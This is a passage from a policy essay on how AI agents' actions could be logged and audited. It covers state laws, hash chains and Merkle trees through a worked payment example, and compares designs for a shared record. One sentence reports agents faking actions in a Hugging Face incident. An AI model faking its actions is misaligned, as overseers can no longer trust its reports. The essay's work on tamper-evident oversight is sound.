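Illinois will give outsiders more access. From 2028, a large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year and provide all the material the audit reasonably needs. An auditor could ask for logs, but the law does not require the developer to keep any. Developers must also publish summaries of their risk assessments in a machine-readable form, which is the closest any of the three states comes to a common format. The law's "Interoperability" section lets companies follow an equivalent federal reporting rule and does not cover joining data.

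New York has the most room to go further. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by Pozza, Scott and White, explains that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can make rules under the act. The office may consider requiring more information after a critical safety incident, which could perhaps include logs. That provision probably doesn't allow it to collect a continuous record of ordinary agent activity. The department also licenses many payment companies, so it already has some authority over one kind of business in the lamp example.

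### How a log can reveal a deleted payment

Companies that keep their own records may delete embarrassing entries before anyone asks for them. The SEC requires brokers to use either storage that nobody can overwrite or a system that records every change. Designers of logs for AI agents often use a hash chain instead, in which each entry's code depends on the previous entry's code.

In a toy version that can be worked out on paper, the payment service logs only amounts. To get the code for a payment, it multiplies the previous code by 10, adds the amount in dollars, divides by 97 and keeps the remainder. For payment 9001, the previous code is 19 and the amount is $4,800. That gives 10 × 19 + 4,800 = 4,990, which leaves a remainder of 43.

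| Payment | Amount | Original code | Code if someone deletes payment 9002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9000 | $310 | 19 | 19 |
| 9001 | $4,800 | 43 | 43 |
| 9002 | $4,800 | 89 | |
| 9003 | $75 | 92 | 20 |

Removing payment 9002 changes the last code from 92 to 20, so anyone who kept a copy of the original code can tell that the log has changed. This toy version is easy to cheat because adding $97 to a payment leaves every code the same. A real hash can have 78 digits, and nobody has a practical way to find a false entry that produces the same hash.

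Someone outside the company needs to hold the copy. Otherwise the payment service can delete the payment, recalculate the later codes and present a log that looks consistent. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) also argues that a log an organization runs alone may show tampering, but outsiders still have to trust the organization.

*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* has each organization sign its own log. A signature stops an agent from later denying an action, unless someone has stolen the signing key, but the organization could still rewrite the log and sign it again. Checking the chain detects an entry missing from the middle but can miss the loss of the last few entries, because the remaining entries can still form a valid chain. Depositing the chain's latest code with an outside body every hour would solve both problems for everything up to the last deposit.

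A Merkle tree serves a similar purpose and makes it easier to prove a single entry. The payment service hashes each of the four payments, combines the hashes in pairs, then combines the two results into one top hash and deposits it. To prove that payment 9002 is in the log, the service shows that payment, the hash of 9003, and the combined hash of the first two payments. Anyone can then recalculate the top hash without seeing the other payments. *Right to History* (2026) cites earlier work in which a log of 80 million events needed only 3 kilobytes of proof.

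Hash chains and Merkle trees are well tested. *NovaFabric* (2026) traces hash chains to Haber and Stornetta's work on timestamps. It also notes that Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites, uses Merkle trees across the internet.

### Events that never reach the log

Neither method can reveal an event that was never logged. If the payment service's software had failed to record payment 9002, the codes would have been 19, 43 and 20 from the start. The outside copy would also be 20, and every check would pass. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which combines hash chains, Merkle trees and outside deposits, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals.

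A hash also protects false entries just as well as true ones, including entries for actions that an agent faked, as agents did in the Hugging Face incident. *AGTP-LOG* (2026), an Internet-Draft (a working document of the Internet Engineering Task Force), would have a separate platform sign the log so that an agent could not forge its own trail. This separation is sensible, but it would help with faked actions only if the platform observed what the agent did rather than just signing the agent's account of it.

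Another company's records can expose some omissions, as they do in the CAT. *AUDITA* (2026) builds on an older system called PeerReview, in which every computer signs its messages and keeps a log for others to check. These records prove which messages a faulty computer signed, and they can clear a computer that behaved correctly of a false accusation. With payment 9001, the supplier could blame the buyer's accounts software when the trace identifier was missing. If every request carried its sender's signature, the payment service could show that both requests came from the supplier.

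Certificate Transparency discourages omissions by making unlogged certificates of little use. Major browsers generally reject a new certificate without proof that it is in a public log. A payment service could likewise require every request from an AI agent to include a receipt from an outside log. This would not help with an agent that breaks into a system, but it could cover many payments and other actions that need the recipient's cooperation.

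### Four designs for the record

A law could require a central repository like the CAT. It could instead require companies to keep their own records in a common format, with shared identifiers, and produce them on request. It could also require them to deposit hashes of those records with an outside body. Or it could require companies to preserve records only after an incident.

The cost figures in this table come from the earlier estimate of about 34 trillion reports a year, and exclude what companies would spend on their own systems.

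| | Central repository | Records on request | Deposited digests | Preservation after an incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Best, because software can look for unmatched reports | Gaps appear only when somebody asks | The same, but later changes are visible | Only what still exists when the duty begins |
| Speed of reconstruction | Days | Weeks | Weeks, or less if the body can match digests | Weeks, if the records survive |
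| Exposure of private data | Highest | Moderate, since each company keeps more for longer | Slightly higher than records on request | Lowest |
| Central cost | About $38 million a year for metadata | Small | Small, unless the body matches every message | Small |
| Legal power needed | Continuous reporting by providers, deployers and tool hosts | Rules on retention, format and access | The same, plus a duty to deposit | A definition of an incident and a duty to preserve |

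In the lamp example, a central repository would have reports from all five companies by the next morning. Software could detect two payments for one invoice before the buyer did. It could also flag the missing trace identifier if both sides had to report each handover. This is the only one of the four designs that could routinely find problems across companies without a complaint. However, it would have to cover a lamp supplier and thousands of similar businesses, which in the United States would almost certainly require an act of Congress.

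If companies provide records only on request, an investigation might start when the buyer notices the second payment three weeks later and complains. An investigator asks the payment service, which names the supplier. The supplier's records lead to P2 and the reply R88, and P2 confirms that its model requested only one charge. If each company takes ten business days to answer, as brokers may for blue sheets, three requests in a row take six weeks. Asking the supplier and the payment service at the same time saves two of those weeks.

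In a dispute over $4,800, the buyer's lawyer would be more likely to investigate than a regulator. Courts can already order companies to hand over relevant records. A law that set only a format and a retention period could therefore be useful even if no new agency enforced access.

Deposited digests would stop the payment service from quietly deleting payment 9002 to avoid a refund. They would make the investigation much faster only if the companies deposited a digest and some identifiers for every message, so that an outside body could match them. The earlier estimate of nine terabytes a day was for this version. If a thousand companies each deposited one 32-byte hash from the top of a Merkle tree every hour, the total would be less than one megabyte a day, but the outside body could not search the record or match one company's messages with another's.

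A provider can preserve records after an incident only if somebody recognises the incident before the records are deleted. If the buyer complains after three weeks, a provider with a 30-day retention limit still has reply R88, but after six weeks it may not. Automated monitors will not always detect the incident first. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people reported 38.3% of the incidents.

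Ezell and colleagues propose a version that would partly address this problem. Developers and deployers would keep complete logs for a default period and extend it if an investigation needed more time. The initial period would be longer for agents that help with financial decisions or can make purchases, which would probably cover the lamp order. Similarly, in 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years after it detected a violation of its usage policies. Logs would still be missing for customers with zero-retention agreements, and Ezell and colleagues suggest strict limits on who may have one.

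Records on request seem the best starting point for disputes like this one, with deposited digests for payments and other important actions. They would cost far less than a central repository, and the investigator already knows at least one of the companies involved. The case for a central repository is stronger when no single company can see the harmful pattern, as with spoofing through several brokers.

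### Who has proposed what

Much of the technical work in 2025 and 2026 concerns records that companies keep themselves. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a standard log format for agents, with required fields for the agent's identity, the kind of action, the outcome and the level of trust. Each record contains a hash of the previous one. The draft cites the EU's logging rules as a reason for the format. *AUDITA* describes what seems to be the same draft as a format for a single writer that does not record how one party's actions led to another's. If so, the format would standardise the supplier's log without connecting it to the payment service's.

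The IETF's *Agent Auditing Architecture* (2026) is closer to what the lamp example needs. Each party would create its own audit records and pass on the context linking a user's intent, the delegation to an agent, its authorization and the final action. Transparency receipts could then prove that a record was in an outside log. The IETF's *Verifiable ACRs* (2026) defines a format for records of agents' conversations and compares it with logging rules in several compliance frameworks. Both are Internet-Drafts with no official standing, and companies may never adopt them.

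Other proposals focus on what companies should report after something goes wrong. Sidhu and colleagues found no standard requirements for monitoring and reporting AI incidents, and offer their own guidelines and a report template. They also compare three existing templates. The European Commission's template identifies the product and its version, and allows a firm account of the cause to wait for a later report. One from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, calls for more technical documents. The OECD's covers whether several interacting systems were involved, so it is the most useful of the three for the lamp example. But a report cannot make up for missing logs. A draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which Ezell and colleagues quote, called for the chain of events only "as far as it is reconstructable".

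The Frontier Model Forum is the most obvious candidate in the industry to keep a shared record. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and in 2025 its members agreed to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying capabilities. The agreement lets members warn each other but doesn't create a shared store of logs. The Forum also lacks two things that make FINRA effective: a law requiring companies to join and a regulator that reviews its rules. Congress could create a self-regulatory organization for AI, but if the largest developers ran it, they would have the same weak incentives as the exchanges that ran the CAT.

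The federal standards agency, NIST, could write a log format but generally cannot make companies use it. New York's new office can make rules, but only for frontier developers with some connection to the state. European authorities will be able to demand logs of high-risk systems, though not of most purchasing agents. Several independent organizations could each run a log of deposited digests, as they do for website certificates, and none would need access to the companies' text.

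### Competition, secrecy and surveillance

A central repository would contain information that AI companies want to keep from one another. Even metadata could show that a large customer had moved from one company to another, or that a company was testing a new model. Competition law limits what rivals may share about their customers and output, so the companies would need strict barriers between their commercial staff and the data to run the record safely. The exchanges faced the same difficulty with the CAT.

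The cost of reporting could also favour large companies, which can spread the price of new software over many more calls. The three states mostly avoid this by putting their heaviest duties on the largest developers. But if the duty to keep records had the same limit, it would leave out the supplier and possibly the payment service, whose logs matter most for investigating the double payment. A legislator could instead limit the duty by type of action, so that a small company would have to log its agents' payments but not their ordinary conversations.

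Trade secrets are a particular problem for configuration records, because an agent's standing instructions and connecting code may be most of what its maker has to sell. Illinois lets a developer require auditors to work on its premises, and bars auditors from taking notes or copies if secrecy requires it. This is a reasonable way to examine one company, but it would work badly for an incident involving several, because an investigator who cannot take P2's records out of the building cannot easily compare them with the supplier's. Digests could help, since the investigator could leave with hashes of the relevant messages and look for the same hashes elsewhere.

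The objection about government surveillance is strongest against a central repository of full text, which would let officials search people's conversations without first going to a company. Removing names would not fully answer the objection. Sidhu and colleagues cite research in which attackers recovered sensitive information even after organizations replaced names with codes or combined the data.

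If companies keep the records, each company can object to a demand for them, as long as the law protects its chance to do so. The EU's Act requires authorities to give reasons for a request and to keep what they receive confidential. In the United States, the Supreme Court ruled in Los Angeles v. Patel on a law that made hotels show their guest registers to the police on demand. It held that a hotel must be able to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand before it faces a penalty for refusing. AI companies are not among the few closely regulated industries that the Court has exempted from this rule, so they could probably claim the same protection. Their users might not hear of a demand, and would then have to rely on the company to contest it.
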